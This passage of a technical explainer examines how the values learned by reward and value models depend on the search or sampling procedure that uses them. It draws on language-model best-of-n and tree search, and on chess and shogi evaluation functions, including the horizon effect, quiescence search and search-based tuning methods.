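# How a reward model's learned content depends on the search or sampling procedure wrapped around it

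## Reward models, value models and the procedures that use them

A reward model is a machine-learning model that rates the output of another system. Developers train it on judgements of output quality made by people or automatic checks, then use it where collecting a new judgement each time would cost too much. A value model predicts how well something unfinished, such as a chess game in progress or the first half of a proof, will turn out. Game-playing programs have used functions of this kind since the 1950s. Large language models, which write text a fragment at a time, now use them too, especially for mathematics and code.

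Reward models and value models are usually used within a procedure that decides which candidates to produce, has the model score them, and keeps or discards them based on the scores. Often the same procedure also produced the model's training data. A learned score may therefore depend on the procedure and become inaccurate when a different one is used. The question is how much of the score depends on the procedure in this way, and how to tell.

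### Generator, scorer and wrapper

The generator proposes candidates. In most recent work, it is a language model writing solutions to a problem. The scorer is any learned function that rates a whole answer, a partial answer or a board position. The wrapper is the search or sampling procedure that calls the scorer and acts on its scores. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) divide the wrapper into a controller that allocates the available computation and a reducer that turns the finished answers into one output. They treat measured accuracy as a property of the whole system rather than of the language model alone.

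Reward models differ in what they score and in what the score means. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes outcome reward models, which give one score to a complete solution, from process reward models (PRMs), which score each step given the steps before it. An outcome model often learns from right-or-wrong labels, so its output is a probability of correctness. It can also learn from pairs of answers by minimising −log σ(R(preferred) − R(rejected)), where R is the score and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. This loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so the scores have no fixed zero, and a score of 3 means little without the score of another answer to the same question.

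With PRMs there is a further ambiguity, because the label on a step can mean two things. A correctness label records whether the step is sound. A value label records the chance that the solution, continued from this point, reaches the right answer. Liu and colleagues note that a logically correct step need not have the higher chance of leading to a correct result. A PRM trained on value labels is a value model in all but name, and it inherits a complication that correctness labels avoid. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, write the value of a step as

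Q^π(prefix, step) = expected correctness of the final answer when policy π writes the remaining steps.

The π is part of the definition. Let a different policy do the continuing, and the correct number changes.

Zhou, Cao and Ye (2026) measured this dependence for the generator in *From Correctness to Utility*. They had several small language models solve mathematics problems with and without a given prefix (the opening part of a solution) and compared the success rates. Averaged over many prefixes at the same point in a solution, the gains rose and fell together across models. For individual prefixes the agreement was only moderate, and it was closer between models of similar ability. A prefix that gives a weak model the missing idea may do little for a strong model that would have found it anyway. The wrapper has the same kind of influence, even when the generator is held fixed.

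### Best-of-n, beam search and Monte Carlo tree search

Best-of-n is the simplest procedure. The wrapper draws n complete answers independently from the generator, scores each, and returns the one with the highest score. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) sets out the algorithm in three lines. The algorithm uses only the order of the scores, so, as Hariri and colleagues point out, any transformation that preserves that order, ties included, leaves the choice unchanged.

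Beam search prunes answers before they are finished. In the version that Setlur and colleagues describe, the wrapper holds up to B partial solutions and samples C possible next steps from each, giving up to B × C longer prefixes. A PRM scores these prefixes, and the wrapper keeps the top B and repeats the process until the solutions are complete. Pruning saves computation, but if the wrapper drops every prefix that leads to a correct answer, continuing the search cannot recover one. According to Hariri and colleagues, ranking prefixes correctly often matters more for choosing which to keep than calibration, which is whether predictions scored 0.7 turn out to be right about 70 per cent of the time.

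Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) comes from computer Go. Coulom, and Kocsis and Szepesvári, proposed it in 2006, and by the account of Świechowski, Godlewski and colleagues (2021), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search*, it took Go programs from the level of an average amateur to that of an advanced one. The method grows a tree of continuations, and each round has four phases:

1. Selection: start at the root and walk down the tree built so far, choosing at each node a branch that has done well or that has had few visits.
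2. Expansion: where the built tree ends, add a new node.
3. Simulation: play or write on from the new node to the end by some quick default method, and note the result. Many systems use a value model's estimate here instead, a practice known in game programming as leaf evaluation.
4. Backpropagation: carry the result back up the path, updating the visit count and the average result of every node on it.

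The usual selection rule, UCT, picks the action a that maximises Q(s,a) + c·√(ln N(s) / N(s,a)). Here Q(s,a) is the average result of taking a in state s, N(s) is the number of visits to s, N(s,a) is the number of times the search has taken a in s, and the constant c sets how strongly the rule favours rarely tried actions. The search can stop at any time and return the action with the best average.

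When a tree search averages scores, their size matters as well as their order. If one branch has led to two answers each scored 0.6, and another to answers scored 0 and 1, the averages are 0.6 and 0.5. Squaring every score changes no answer's rank, so best-of-n would behave exactly as before, but the averages become 0.36 and 0.5 and the tree search favours the second branch instead. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, recommend averaging for mathematics, where a single success may be a lucky guess from flawed reasoning. For code they recommend passing the maximum up the tree, because one program that passes its tests is enough and the failed attempts do no harm.

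Reinforcement learning also optimises against a scorer, by adjusting the generator's parameters so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) treats it and best-of-n as two ways of raising the same score. Wei and colleagues stress that a search uses the reward on one problem and then discards it, while reinforcement learning builds it into the model's parameters permanently. Developers also combine the two by using the solutions that a search finds to train both generators and reward models.

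*From Mathematical Reasoning to Code* (2025) compared wrappers around process reward models and found that best-of-n did best when computing time was short. MCTS overtook it as the budget grew, with beam search in between. This comparison ranks the wrappers but doesn't show whether the correct score for a given prefix depends on the wrapper, a question that a small example settles.

### A prefix with more than one correct value

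Suppose a generator has produced two partial solutions to the same problem, prefix A and prefix B, and finished answers are scored from 0 to 1. Every continuation of A ends in an answer that scores 0.6. A continuation of B ends in an answer that scores 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise.

Every continuation of prefix A earns 0.6, while a continuation of prefix B earns 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise. If the system writes one continuation and submits it, A is better, with an expected reward of 0.6 against 0.3. If the system instead draws four continuations of its chosen prefix and a perfect selector returns the best, A is still worth 0.6 because all its continuations earn the same. B is now worth 0.76, because it fails only if all four continuations fail, which happens with probability 0.7⁴ = 0.24. B needs at least three draws to overtake A, since it is worth 0.51 with two and 0.66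 with three.

The values 0.3 and 0.76 are both exact for the same prefix and the same generator. They differ because they assume different search or sampling procedures, and the value of a prefix is undefined until that procedure is specified.

Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, define the value of a partial answer in terms of the sampling procedure. Their V_N(s) is the expected maximum reward over N independent continuations of a partial answer s, and they use it to decide which partial answer gets the remaining budget. The reversal can occur even without all-or-nothing outcomes like those of prefix B. If rewards follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then V_N = μ + σE(N), where E(N) is the expected maximum of N standard normal draws. Suppose one prefix has mean 0.6 and standard deviation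 0.1, and another has mean 0.3 and standard deviation 0.3. The second has the higher V_N once E(N) exceeds 1.5, which happens at ten draws. Real reward distributions are less regular, but Li and colleagues found that the upper tail, which determines the maximum, was close to normal in the language-model samples they examined.

If the wrapper may mix prefixes, the value of the next draw depends on what the wrapper already holds. With four draws, the best plan is to take one from A and three from B. At least one of the three draws from B succeeds with probability 0.66, and the wrapper can use A's answer if none does. The expected result is 0.86, better than four draws from either prefix alone. When the wrapper holds nothing, a draw from A adds 0.6 and a draw from B adds 0.3. Once it has A's answer, a second draw from A adds nothing, and a draw from B adds 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12.

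Hariri and colleagues describe in general terms how the ideal score for a prefix depends on the search. If the search commits to one prefix and returns one completion, the ideal score is the expected result of continuing from that prefix. If the search instead collects a bank of answers and chooses among them at the end, the value of expanding a prefix depends on the search's history, which the usual scores (probability of correctness, process reward, average outcome of sampled continuations) leave out. A scorer that takes only the problem and the prefix as input cannot represent this dependence, however well it is trained.

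### Search artifacts and selected errors

A value model trained on outcomes from the best-of-4 system learns 0.76 for B and 0.6 for A. If it is then used in a system that writes a single continuation, that system will choose B, which yields 0.3 on average, when A would have yielded 0.6. Conversely, a model trained on single continuations makes a best-of-4 system choose A, which yields 0.16 less than B. Both models fit their training data perfectly, so a larger network or dataset would not change these choices.

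A search artifact is a part of a learned score that is right only for the wrapper the scorer had in training. Write V_w(s) for the true value of a state s under wrapper w. A scorer trained under w outputs V_w(s) + e(s), where e(s) is ordinary error from noisy labels, too little data or too small a model. If somebody then deploys it under another wrapper w′, the score misses the number that the new system needs by

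[V_w(s) − V_w′(s)] + e(s).

The bracketed term is the artifact. It disappears if the wrapper stays the same, and more data from the old wrapper will not shrink it. Ordinary error, e(s), does shrink with more data and is present whether or not the wrapper changes. In practice the two are not fully separate, because the training wrapper also affects e(s) by influencing which states the scorer saw often enough to learn well.

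A reward model's dependence on a search or sampling procedure can be deliberate. Setlur and colleagues score a step by how much it changes the success rate of a second policy, the "prover", which may be a best-of-K version of the generator. A very strong prover can solve the problem from almost any step, so its success rate changes little whether the step is useful or not. They found that the generator improved more with provers whose K was above 1 but not too large.

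A wrapper can also make a finished scorer less reliable, even one that was trained without it. The wrapper selects for high scores, which may come from good answers or from scoring errors in an answer's favour. In a slightly changed version of prefix B, 30 per cent of continuations are still right, 68 per cent are wrong and get low scores, and 2 per cent are wrong but score higher than all the others. Best-of-n then returns a right answer only if at least one of the n draws is right and none falls in the 2 per cent, which has probability 0.98ⁿ − 0.68ⁿ.

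| Draws | Prefix A | Prefix B, perfect selector | Prefix B, selector with the 2% flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| 8 | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| 32 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.13 |

Every row uses the same flawed scorer. With four draws the flaw does little harm, but with a hundred it determines the result in nearly every case. This is overoptimisation, in which true quality falls while the score being maximised keeps rising. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n is subject to it once n passes a critical size.

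People confuse the two effects because in both cases a scorer that did well under one wrapper can do badly under another. But either effect can occur without the other. The value model that gives B exactly 0.76 has no error for a search to select, yet it is still wrong for single draws. A reward model for finished proofs may have learned from proofs produced without search, and its targets don't depend on the wrapper because a proof's validity doesn't depend on how it was found. It can still fail when used to choose among a hundred draws. Retraining under the new wrapper removes an artifact, whereas selected errors call for a more accurate scorer or a wrapper that maximises less hard.

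A wrapper can shape a score during training in several ways. If developers tune an evaluation function inside a program that looks only a few moves ahead, the fitted numbers may come to compensate for what the search misses. Labels that record how continuations turned out are specific to one way of continuing, as with the 0.3 and the 0.76. And if a search chose the training examples, the scorer has been trained on the states that search visits and perhaps very little on the rest. Selection among errors can happen without any of this training history, as soon as somebody starts maximising the output of an imperfect scorer.

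## The horizon effect and quiescence search in game programs

In a chess program, the wrapper is a search through moves and replies, and the scorer is an evaluation function that rates the positions where the search stops. Shannon (1950) described this arrangement in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, years before any program could play a complete game. He estimated that a typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move and one reply give roughly a thousand possibilities, and a forty-move game gives about 10¹²⁰. No computer could search them all, so the program had to stop early and estimate how good each position was.

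Shannon's evaluation function is mostly a count of material. It gives a queen 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1, and subtracts Black's total from White's. It also makes small corrections, such as taking off half a point for each isolated pawn and adding a tenth of a point for each available move. The search applies this function to the positions at its final depth, called leaves, and works backwards by minimax, taking the highest of the scores below at White's turns and the lowest at Black's. In Shannon's illustration White has three moves, and Black's best replies lead to scores of +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the first. Programmers measure depth in plies, where one ply is one move by one side.

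Shannon himself pointed out that a material count means little halfway through an exchange. Suppose material is level, and the last move the search considers is a white queen taking a defended pawn. The leaf scores +1 because White has won a pawn, but Black's next move takes the queen, so the true balance is 1 − 9 = −8. Worse, the search favours lines that end this way, because every capture on the last ply appears to win material.

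Shannon proposed searching until a position passed a rough stability test (no check, and no piece under attack by a less valuable one), with a limit of about ten moves. He designed the evaluation function around this search from the start. He deliberately left out forks, in which one piece attacks two at once, and some other tactical devices, because following the actual moves accounts for them better. The function was meant to cover advantages that outlast the search, such as pawn structure.

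### The horizon effect

A stability test solves only part of the problem. *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (Berliner, 1973) introduced the term "horizon effect" for errors caused by the interaction between the evaluation function and the rules for ending the search. Berliner developed the idea in a doctoral thesis, *Chess as Problem Solving* (1974), and distinguished a negative and a positive form.

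In the negative form, the program delays a loss it cannot avoid until the loss falls outside the search. Suppose material is level, White has a trapped bishop worth 3, and the program searches four plies. Black needs one move to attack the bishop and another to take it, so if White does nothing useful, the capture comes on the fourth ply and the search returns −3. But White has two pawns it can push with a threat, and each time Black has to respond by taking the pawn. Each push loses White 1 point and uses up two plies. After one push, the capture of the bishop comes on the sixth ply, beyond the search.

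| White's turn | Score for letting the bishop go | Score for giving up a pawn first | What the program does |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | −3 | −1 | Gives up a pawn |
| Second | −4 | −2 | Gives up the other pawn |
| Third | −5 | No pawn left to give | Loses the bishop |

On its second turn the program reports −2, and it ends at −5, two points worse than if it had given up the bishop immediately. The evaluation function counted the material correctly in every position it scored.

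Berliner's own example, which ChessBase's *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* retells in modern notation, also has a trapped white bishop, on a4. With a three-ply search, the program pushes a pawn to attack a knight, Black takes the pawn, and White retreats the bishop. The search ends there with the bishop apparently safe, although Black can still trap it with a single pawn move. Berliner expected the program to try giving a rook for a bishop next, and he had watched programs continue in this way for five or six moves, going from well ahead to hopelessly behind. A longer search does not necessarily help. *Computer Chess and Search* (Marsland, 1991) gives a position in which even an eight-ply search might score a doomed queen as saved after sacrificing four pawns.

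In the positive form, the program pursues a gain that will not last, or takes a real one too soon. In one of Berliner's positions, White would like a knight on a strong central square, but Black can drive it away with one pawn move. If White first exchanges pawns and then rooks, the knight reaches the square on the last ply of a five-ply search, which does not include Black's pawn move. The program therefore starts the exchanges, even though Black can drive the knight away on the next move.

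In another position, a white pawn is close to promotion. Pushing it immediately wins a knight for the pawn, which a three-ply search can find. Two preparatory bishop moves would have forced the pawn through to become a queen without letting Black give up the knight for it, but that result lies beyond the third ply. Berliner thought the program lacked the knowledge that a passed pawn may be worth more later, and a way to check whether it is. He did not blame the tree search for this error.

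As a partial remedy, some programs of the time already searched a new best line two plies further before settling on it, to check that the advantage was still there. This catches a threat that one delaying move has hidden, but Berliner pointed out that it can still miss threats needing two or more moves.

### Quiescence search line by line

The usual repair for unfinished exchanges is quiescence search, a narrow extra search that begins where the main one stops. By 1973, as *Research Re* (2024) recounts, the leading program Chess 4.0 searched every move to a fixed depth and then ran a quiescence search at the leaves. In its basic form, the routine considers only captures:

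```
quiesce(position, alpha, beta):
1   best = evaluate(position)
2   if best >= beta: return best
3   alpha = max(alpha, best)
4   for each capture in position:
5       score = -quiesce(position after capture, -beta, -alpha)
6       best = max(best, score)
7       if best >= beta: return best
8       alpha = max(alpha, best)
9   return best
```

All scores are from the viewpoint of the player to move, so a position worth 8 to one player is worth −8 to the other. The two bounds, alpha and beta, come from the main search. Alpha is the score the player to move can already get elsewhere in the tree. Beta is the most the opponent has to allow, given the options available earlier in the tree. If the position is worth beta or more to the player to move, the opponent will choose one of those options instead, so the position's exact value doesn't matter.

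Line 1 computes the stand-pat score, the value of making no capture. Captures are optional in chess, and the routine assumes that some quiet move will keep the position at least as good as it is now. Line 2 stops if this score reaches beta. Otherwise, line 3 raises alpha to the stand-pat score, so a capture counts only if it beats that score.

Lines 4 to 8 try the captures in turn. Line 5 plays a capture, calls the same routine for the opponent with the bounds negated and swapped, and negates the result. Line 6 keeps the best result so far. Line 7 ends the loop as soon as a result reaches beta, and line 8 raises alpha again. When no captures remain, line 9 returns the best score found, which is the stand-pat score if no capture improved on it.

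The routine needs no depth limit because every capture removes a piece, so captures eventually run out. Many programs also search moves that give check, but checks can go on forever, as UC Irvine's *Which nodes to search?* (1999) warns, so a program must limit them. A player in check also cannot stand pat, because the player must get out of check. *Quiescent Search* (2026), a walk-through of the Stockfish chess engine's code, shows the same stand-pat test and capture loop, with a separate rule that returns a checkmate score when a player in check has no legal move.

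In the queen and pawn example, suppose White already has a quiet alternative worth 0. After the queen takes the pawn, it is Black's move and beta is 0. The stand-pat score is −1 because Black is a pawn down. This is below beta, so the routine tries captures, and Black takes the queen. White is now 8 points down and has nothing to capture, so the inner call returns −8, which line 5 negates to +8 for Black. That exceeds beta and the loop ends. The main search receives −8 for White's queen move instead of +1, and White plays the quiet move.

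### Quiet threats and search extensions

Quiescence search does not detect that the bishop is trapped. When the four-ply search ends, Black has just attacked the bishop and it is White's turn. White has no useful capture, so the routine returns the stand-pat score of −1. That score rests on the assumption that some quiet move holds the position, and here none does. Forks cause the same failure, because a player with two pieces under attack may be able to save only one. Marsland lists forks and checkmate threats among the weaknesses of quiescence searches at the time. The routine also misses slow plans without captures, such as walking the king across the board to attack undefended pawns.

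Berliner wanted the extra search to settle everything the evaluation function rewards, not only material. If the function gives points for a knight on a central square, the program should check whether the knight can stay there. He also argued that the negative horizon effect would disappear if the main search and the quiescence search considered moves by the same rules. In his own program, he tried to let the search end naturally, without an outside depth limit. It solved some deep tactical problems, but by his account it did not play a good complete game.

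Other programmers kept the fixed depth and extended particular lines beyond it. *Singular Extensions* (Anantharaman, Campbell and Hsu, 1990) describes searching further wherever one move is much better than all the alternatives. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001), about the IBM program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, describes a case much like the trapped bishop, in which White has an unstoppable threat and Black has a string of delaying moves that each demand a precise answer. Searching two plies further for each delaying move and its reply would exactly cancel the delay, but doing this every time makes the search grow out of control. Deep Blue therefore gave each pair a fraction of those two plies as credit, and extended a line only when enough credit had built up along it.

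Campbell and colleagues estimate that in two positions from the 1997 match, the extensions let a smaller version of the machine, with a nominal depth of 12 plies, follow some lines to nearly 40. The extensions reduced the depth of the rest of the search by about two plies. The quiescence search could also run one ply further when the player to move had several pieces open to capture, a case where standing pat is a bad guess.

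Even then, the problem did not go away entirely. Deep Blue used different kinds of search in software near the start of the tree and in its chess chips near the leaves, and Campbell and colleagues note that this difference could itself cause horizon effects. This fits Berliner's diagnosis, since wherever the rules of a search change, a sequence of moves may look better simply because of where its consequences fall.

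### Errors that cost nothing

Quiescence search changes what the evaluation function has to get right. According to UC Irvine's *Which nodes to search?* (1997), the program now calls the function only on positions where no capture is about to change the score. In the routine above this isn't literally true, because line 1 evaluates every position it reaches, including unsettled ones. But the score of an unsettled position affects the result only if no capture beats it. Leaving aside the shortcuts that alpha and beta allow, and writing f(s) for the evaluation of position s and q(s) for the result of the quiescence search, the routine computes

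q(s) = max( f(s), the largest −q(s′) over all positions s′ that a capture leads to ).

In the queen example, the capture is worth 8 to Black, so the result is 8 whether f(s) is −1, 7 or −100. The evaluation function can be badly wrong about this position without changing any move the program plays. In *Tactics in training data*, the chess programmer jonkr, who trains an evaluation network on quiet positions, therefore sees no reason to worry if the network alone gives the highest score to a move that leaves a queen hanging. If the program still gives the queen away after searching, he suspects a bug.

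The dependence is looser here than in the earlier example of prefix B, which had one correct value for single draws and another for best-of-4. For an unsettled chess position, any score within a range works with the wrapper. If developers judge an evaluation function only by how well the complete program plays, that test does not favour the true score over any other in the range.

However, the evaluation function can safely overlook only the opportunities that the capture loop will find. A score that is too low for the player to move does no harm if a capture corrects it, but line 1 accepts a score that is too high, as it does with the trapped bishop. The evaluation function therefore has to account for dangers that the loop will miss.

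Programmers also adjust the search to suit the evaluation function. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, notes that getting quiescence search to work takes much experimentation with each program's evaluation function. A routine that works well with one function may therefore work poorly with another.

### Predictions for other scorers

If reward models and value models depend on their wrappers as chess evaluation functions do, their errors should be largest on states whose scores the wrapper never uses. One could test this by comparing a model's scores with a more accurate reference, both on those states and on states whose scores the wrapper does use. Larger errors on the unused states would not be conclusive alone, since a model may also do badly on states that were rare in its training data.

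A scorer should also fail if developers remove the settling step it has relied on. Without quiescence search, an evaluation function tuned only for calm positions again scores the queen's capture of the pawn at +1. The equivalent for a language model might be a scorer trained on completed solution steps that is then used by a new wrapper to score unfinished ones. Researchers can compare such a scorer with one trained without the settling step. Both face the same harder task, so a larger drop in performance for the scorer trained with the settling step would point to a search artifact rather than the difficulty of the task.

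Finally, we should expect a search to delay bad outcomes past whatever point the scorer rates. This can happen without any flaw in training, since the material count in the bishop example was exact. The sign of it is a score that keeps falling, for example from −1 to −2 to −5, as the program follows its own best-rated line. The score should fall more steeply on lines the search selected than on lines picked at random. Scoring a few steps later would catch the shorter delays, but a search that can find longer ones would still tend to choose them.

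## Chess and shogi evaluation functions tuned through a search

Shannon chose the weights in his evaluation function by hand, knowing that a search would handle exchanges and forks. A program that learns its weights needs a target for each score. A search can supply that target because looking a few moves ahead usually gives a better judgement than the evaluation function alone. From the 1950s onwards, programmers therefore ran the search during training as well as play. Their methods differ in which position's score they change and what they move it towards, and these choices affect how closely the weights depend on the search.

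### Samuel's checkers program

Samuel's 1959 paper *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* described a program that scored positions with a weighted sum of terms, the most important being piece advantage. The program searched at least three plies ahead and continued while captures were pending, up to 20 plies, so most of the positions it scored were fairly settled.

On each turn the program saved the position's static score, calculated without any search. On the next turn it ran a search and compared the new score with the saved one. If the new score was higher, the earlier evaluation had probably been too low, so the program shifted weight towards the terms that had counted in its own favour. If the new score was lower, it shifted weight the other way. Samuel wanted the score of the current position to resemble the score at the end of the expected line of play. A program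 that did this perfectly would in effect always be looking ahead to the end of the game.

A function that scores every position as zero agrees with its own search, so agreement between a score and a later search isn't enough to make the score useful. Samuel therefore fixed the piece-advantage term by hand and let the program adjust only the others. According to Samuel, a program could learn to play better than the person who wrote it in 8 to 10 hours of machine time.

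### TDLeaf and KnightCap

Samuel's method was an early form of temporal difference learning, which adjusts each prediction towards a later one. A general version, TD(λ), produced TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that competed with the best human players while looking only one move ahead. Chess needs a deeper search. In *TDLeaf(λ)*, Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver adapted TD(λ) to work with deeper searches.

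Let x_1, …, x_N be the positions at the learning program's successive turns in one game, and let J(x, w) be the evaluation of position x with weights w. For the final position, J stands for the actual result. TD(λ) first computes the change from each prediction to the next,

d_t = J(x_{t+1}, w) − J(x_t, w),

and after the game it updates the weights:

w ← w + α · Σ_{t=1}^{N−1} ∇J(x_t, w) · Σ_{j=t}^{N−1} λ^{j−t} · d_j.

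The constant α sets the size of the step. The gradient ∇J(x_t, w) measures how much each weight affects the score of x_t. When the evaluation is a weighted sum, the gradient is the list of feature values, such as the number of extra knights. The constant λ lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the update moves each score towards the next score, and at 1 it moves every score towards the final result.

TDLeaf(λ) applies the same update to different positions. A search from x_t finds a best line for both sides, and its value for x_t is the evaluation of the leaf l_t where that line ends. TDLeaf replaces x_t with l_t everywhere:

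d_t = J(l_{t+1}, w) − J(l_t, w),

w ← w + α · Σ_{t=1}^{N−1} ∇J(l_t, w) · Σ_{j=t}^{N−1} λ^{j−t} · d_j.

The program has to store only one leaf per turn. A change in the weights can switch the best line to another leaf, and at the switching point the gradient has more than one possible value. Baxter and colleagues show that such points make up a negligible set of weights, and at those points the program picks one of the leaves.

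An exchange of knights, with λ = 0 and a knight worth 3, shows why the substitution matters. Black has just captured a white knight with a knight, and White, the learning program, is about to recapture. White is 3 points down on the board, but material is level at the leaf and on White's next turn. When TD(λ) is applied to the board positions, the score rises from −3 to 0. Because White is missing a knight in the earlier position, the update lowers the value of a knight, as if being a knight down were harmless. TDLeaf compares 0 with 0 and changes nothing.

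The main test used a chess program called KnightCap, and *Learning To Play Chess Using Temporal Differences* (Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver, 2001) gives the fullest account of it. KnightCap began with values of 1 point for a pawn, 4 for a knight or bishop, 6 for a rook and 12 for a queen, and every other weight was zero. It played 25 games on the Free Internet Chess Server without learning and earned a rating of 1650, about the level of a B-grade human player. After 308 games of learning over three days, its rating was 2150, the level of a human master. Ratings on the server had a standard deviation of about 50 points, and the shorter *TDLeaf(λ)* paper reports a final rating of 2110. Two repeat runs reached a similar level, although one took nearly twice as many games, partly because the program had less memory.

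The sensible starting values helped a great deal. When every weight started at the value of a pawn, the rating rose only from about 1250 to 1550 in more than 1,000 games. Varied opponents helped too. A version that learned from 600 games against itself scored 11 per cent against the version trained on the server.

Baxter and colleagues also tried a variant, TD-directed(λ), which chose moves with the same deep search but updated the scores of positions on the board. It gained 200 points in 300 games and peaked lower than TDLeaf. Both versions played with a search, so the comparison tests which positions to update, not whether search helps. The comparison wasn't tightly controlled, because the programs met different opponents on a live server, but a gap of about 300 points is large compared with the noise in the ratings. Baxter and colleagues attribute the gap to leaves being a very different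 mix of positions from those on the board. Misleading updates during exchanges, as in the knight example, may be part of the reason.

With a larger set of features, KnightCap easily beat Crafty, a strong public chess program, when Crafty was limited to the same search depth. KnightCap still lost heavily to faster programs that searched deeper. Baxter and colleagues doubted that better weights could close this gap, because the evaluation function would have to predict tactics without searching them.

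Beal and Smith (1997) independently developed much the same method and used it to learn only the values of the chess pieces, through self-play. The learned values did at least as well in play as the ones in elementary chess books.

### RootStrap and TreeStrap

TDLeaf's target depends on later play in a real game, so an opponent's blunder can make an earlier position look better than it was. KnightCap partly avoided this by ignoring rises in the score unless it had predicted the opponent's move. *Bootstrapping from Game Tree Search* (Veness, Silver and colleagues, 2009) removed the dependence on later play by taking both the score and its target from a single search.

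Their first method, RootStrap, moves the static score H(s) of the position on the board towards the search's value V(s) for the same position. For an evaluation that is a weighted sum of features φ(s), the update is

δ = V(s) − H(s), Δw = η · δ · φ(s),

where η is the step size. TreeStrap does this for every position inside the search tree, using the value that the search has backed up to each one.

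When alpha-beta search stops searching a position early, it finds only a bound on the position's value. TreeStrap then changes the position's static score only if that score is outside the bound. If the search has shown that a position is worth at least 2, TreeStrap raises a static score of 1.5 towards 2 but leaves a score of 3 unchanged.

Veness and colleagues trained a chess program called Meep with each method, starting from small random weights and using only self-play. They then ran a tournament of about 16,000 games between the resulting versions.

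| Method | Position whose score changes | Target | Best rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | None | None | 250 |
| TDLeaf | End of the best line | Search value at the next turn | 1068 |
| RootStrap with alpha-beta | Position on the board | Its value in the same search | 1362 |
| TreeStrap with full minimax | Every position inside the tree | Its value in the same search | 1807 |
| TreeStrap with alpha-beta | Every position inside the tree | Its value, or a bound on it, in the same search | 2157 |

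The ratings use the Elo scale, on which a lead of 100 points means an expected score of about 64 per cent. They are relative to the untrained version, so they don't translate into human ratings. This comparison is much better controlled than KnightCap's, since the versions used the same 1,812 features and the same time limits for training games. However, it tests TDLeaf with random starting weights and self-play, which were already known to suit it badly, so it doesn't show how the methods would compare with KnightCap's starting values and opponents.

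On the Internet Chess Club, the weights TreeStrap learned from self-play were rated between 1950 and 2197. Those it learned from games against Shredder, a commercial program of grandmaster strength, were rated between 2154 and 2338.

Part of TreeStrap's advantage comes from using more of the data in each search. Veness and colleagues also argue that positions from real games are a poor sample of what a search has to score, because many positions in a search tree follow moves that no sensible player would make. An inaccurate score for one of these positions can travel up the tree and change the chosen move. Training only on positions from real games therefore leaves errors in the scores of positions that the search often needs to evaluate accurately.

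TreeStrap and TDLeaf also differ in what the evaluation function has to learn. TDLeaf changes the score at the end of the best line but not the score of the unsettled position before it. TreeStrap moves the unsettled position's own score towards the result of the search, so the evaluation function has to account for captures that haven't been played yet. If this worked perfectly at depth D, a later search of depth k would be as good as an old search of depth k + D. Repeated without error, the process would lead to the true value of each position under best play, which doesn't depend on any search. A weighted sum of 1,812 features cannot represent all those values exactly, so in practice the weights are a compromise across the positions that the training search visited.

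### Minimax Tree Optimization in shogi

Evaluation functions can also be trained to match the moves that strong players chose. Hoki and Kaneko (2014), in *Large-Scale Optimization for Evaluation Functions with Minimax Search*, trained Bonanza this way. Bonanza plays shogi, a Japanese relative of chess in which players can put captured pieces back on the board. Their method, Minimax Tree Optimization, adjusts the weights until a search ranks the expert's move above the alternatives.

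For each training position p, let d be the expert's move and m any other legal move. Let s(p.m, w) be the value that a search gives to the position after move m, from the viewpoint of the player who made it. The main part of the objective is

J(w) = Σ_p Σ_{m≠d} T( s(p.d, w) − s(p.m, w) ), with T(x) = 1 / (1 + e^{ax}) and a > 0.

T is close to 0 when the expert's move scores well above the alternative, and close to 1 when it scores well below. The total is therefore a smooth approximation of the number of alternatives that the search wrongly scores above the expert's move, and training adjusts the evaluation function to reduce it.

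Training alternates between searching and adjusting the weights. The program searches the position after every legal move and records the leaf that supplied each score. It then treats each search value as the static evaluation of its recorded leaf and moves every weight by a small fixed amount in the direction that reduces J. Searching takes most of the time, so the program makes 32 adjustments before it searches again. Most experiments used a one-ply search followed by quiescence search. Hoki and Kaneko cite Tesauro's earlier finding that quiescence search during training produces better evaluation functions.

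Multiplying every weight by the same positive number leaves all the program's moves unchanged. Hoki and Kaneko therefore fix the sum of the thirteen piece values, and they add a penalty that pulls the remaining weights towards zero to prevent overfitting. As with reward models trained on pairs of answers, only differences between scores matter. The weights are trained to rank leaves so that the search imitates experts, not to predict who will win.

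The search affects even the simplest weights. Hoki and Kaneko plotted J while varying two piece values at a time, and found creases in the surface where the two values are equal. With a silver general (a minor piece) valued at 477, the search chooses to win a bishop if the bishop is worth more than 477, and to win a silver if the bishop is worth less. The best lines lead to different leaves on either side of 477, so the slope of J changes suddenly there. The effect of a small change in the bishop's value therefore depends on which exchanges the search would choose at that value.

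Hoki and Kaneko trained the full evaluation function, which had more than 40 million weights, on about 4.5 million expert moves. A shallow search with these weights chose the expert's move in 37 per cent of test positions. In a separate comparison with about 61,000 weights, the program's win rate against a fixed opponent rose from 11.2 to 59.4 per cent during training. A program trained on the same features with an older method, comparison training, never won more than 19.5 per cent of its games. Both methods trained on leaves found by a search, so the difference reflects better optimisation and is little evidence of the value of searching during training.

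Programmers can also treat the whole engine as a black box and adjust its settings by how well it plays. According to Chessprogramming Wiki's *Automated Tuning*, this approach has the advantage of accounting for how search and evaluation interact, but it becomes slow as the number of weights grows. It would probably be impractical for tuning 40 million weights.

### Search depth during training

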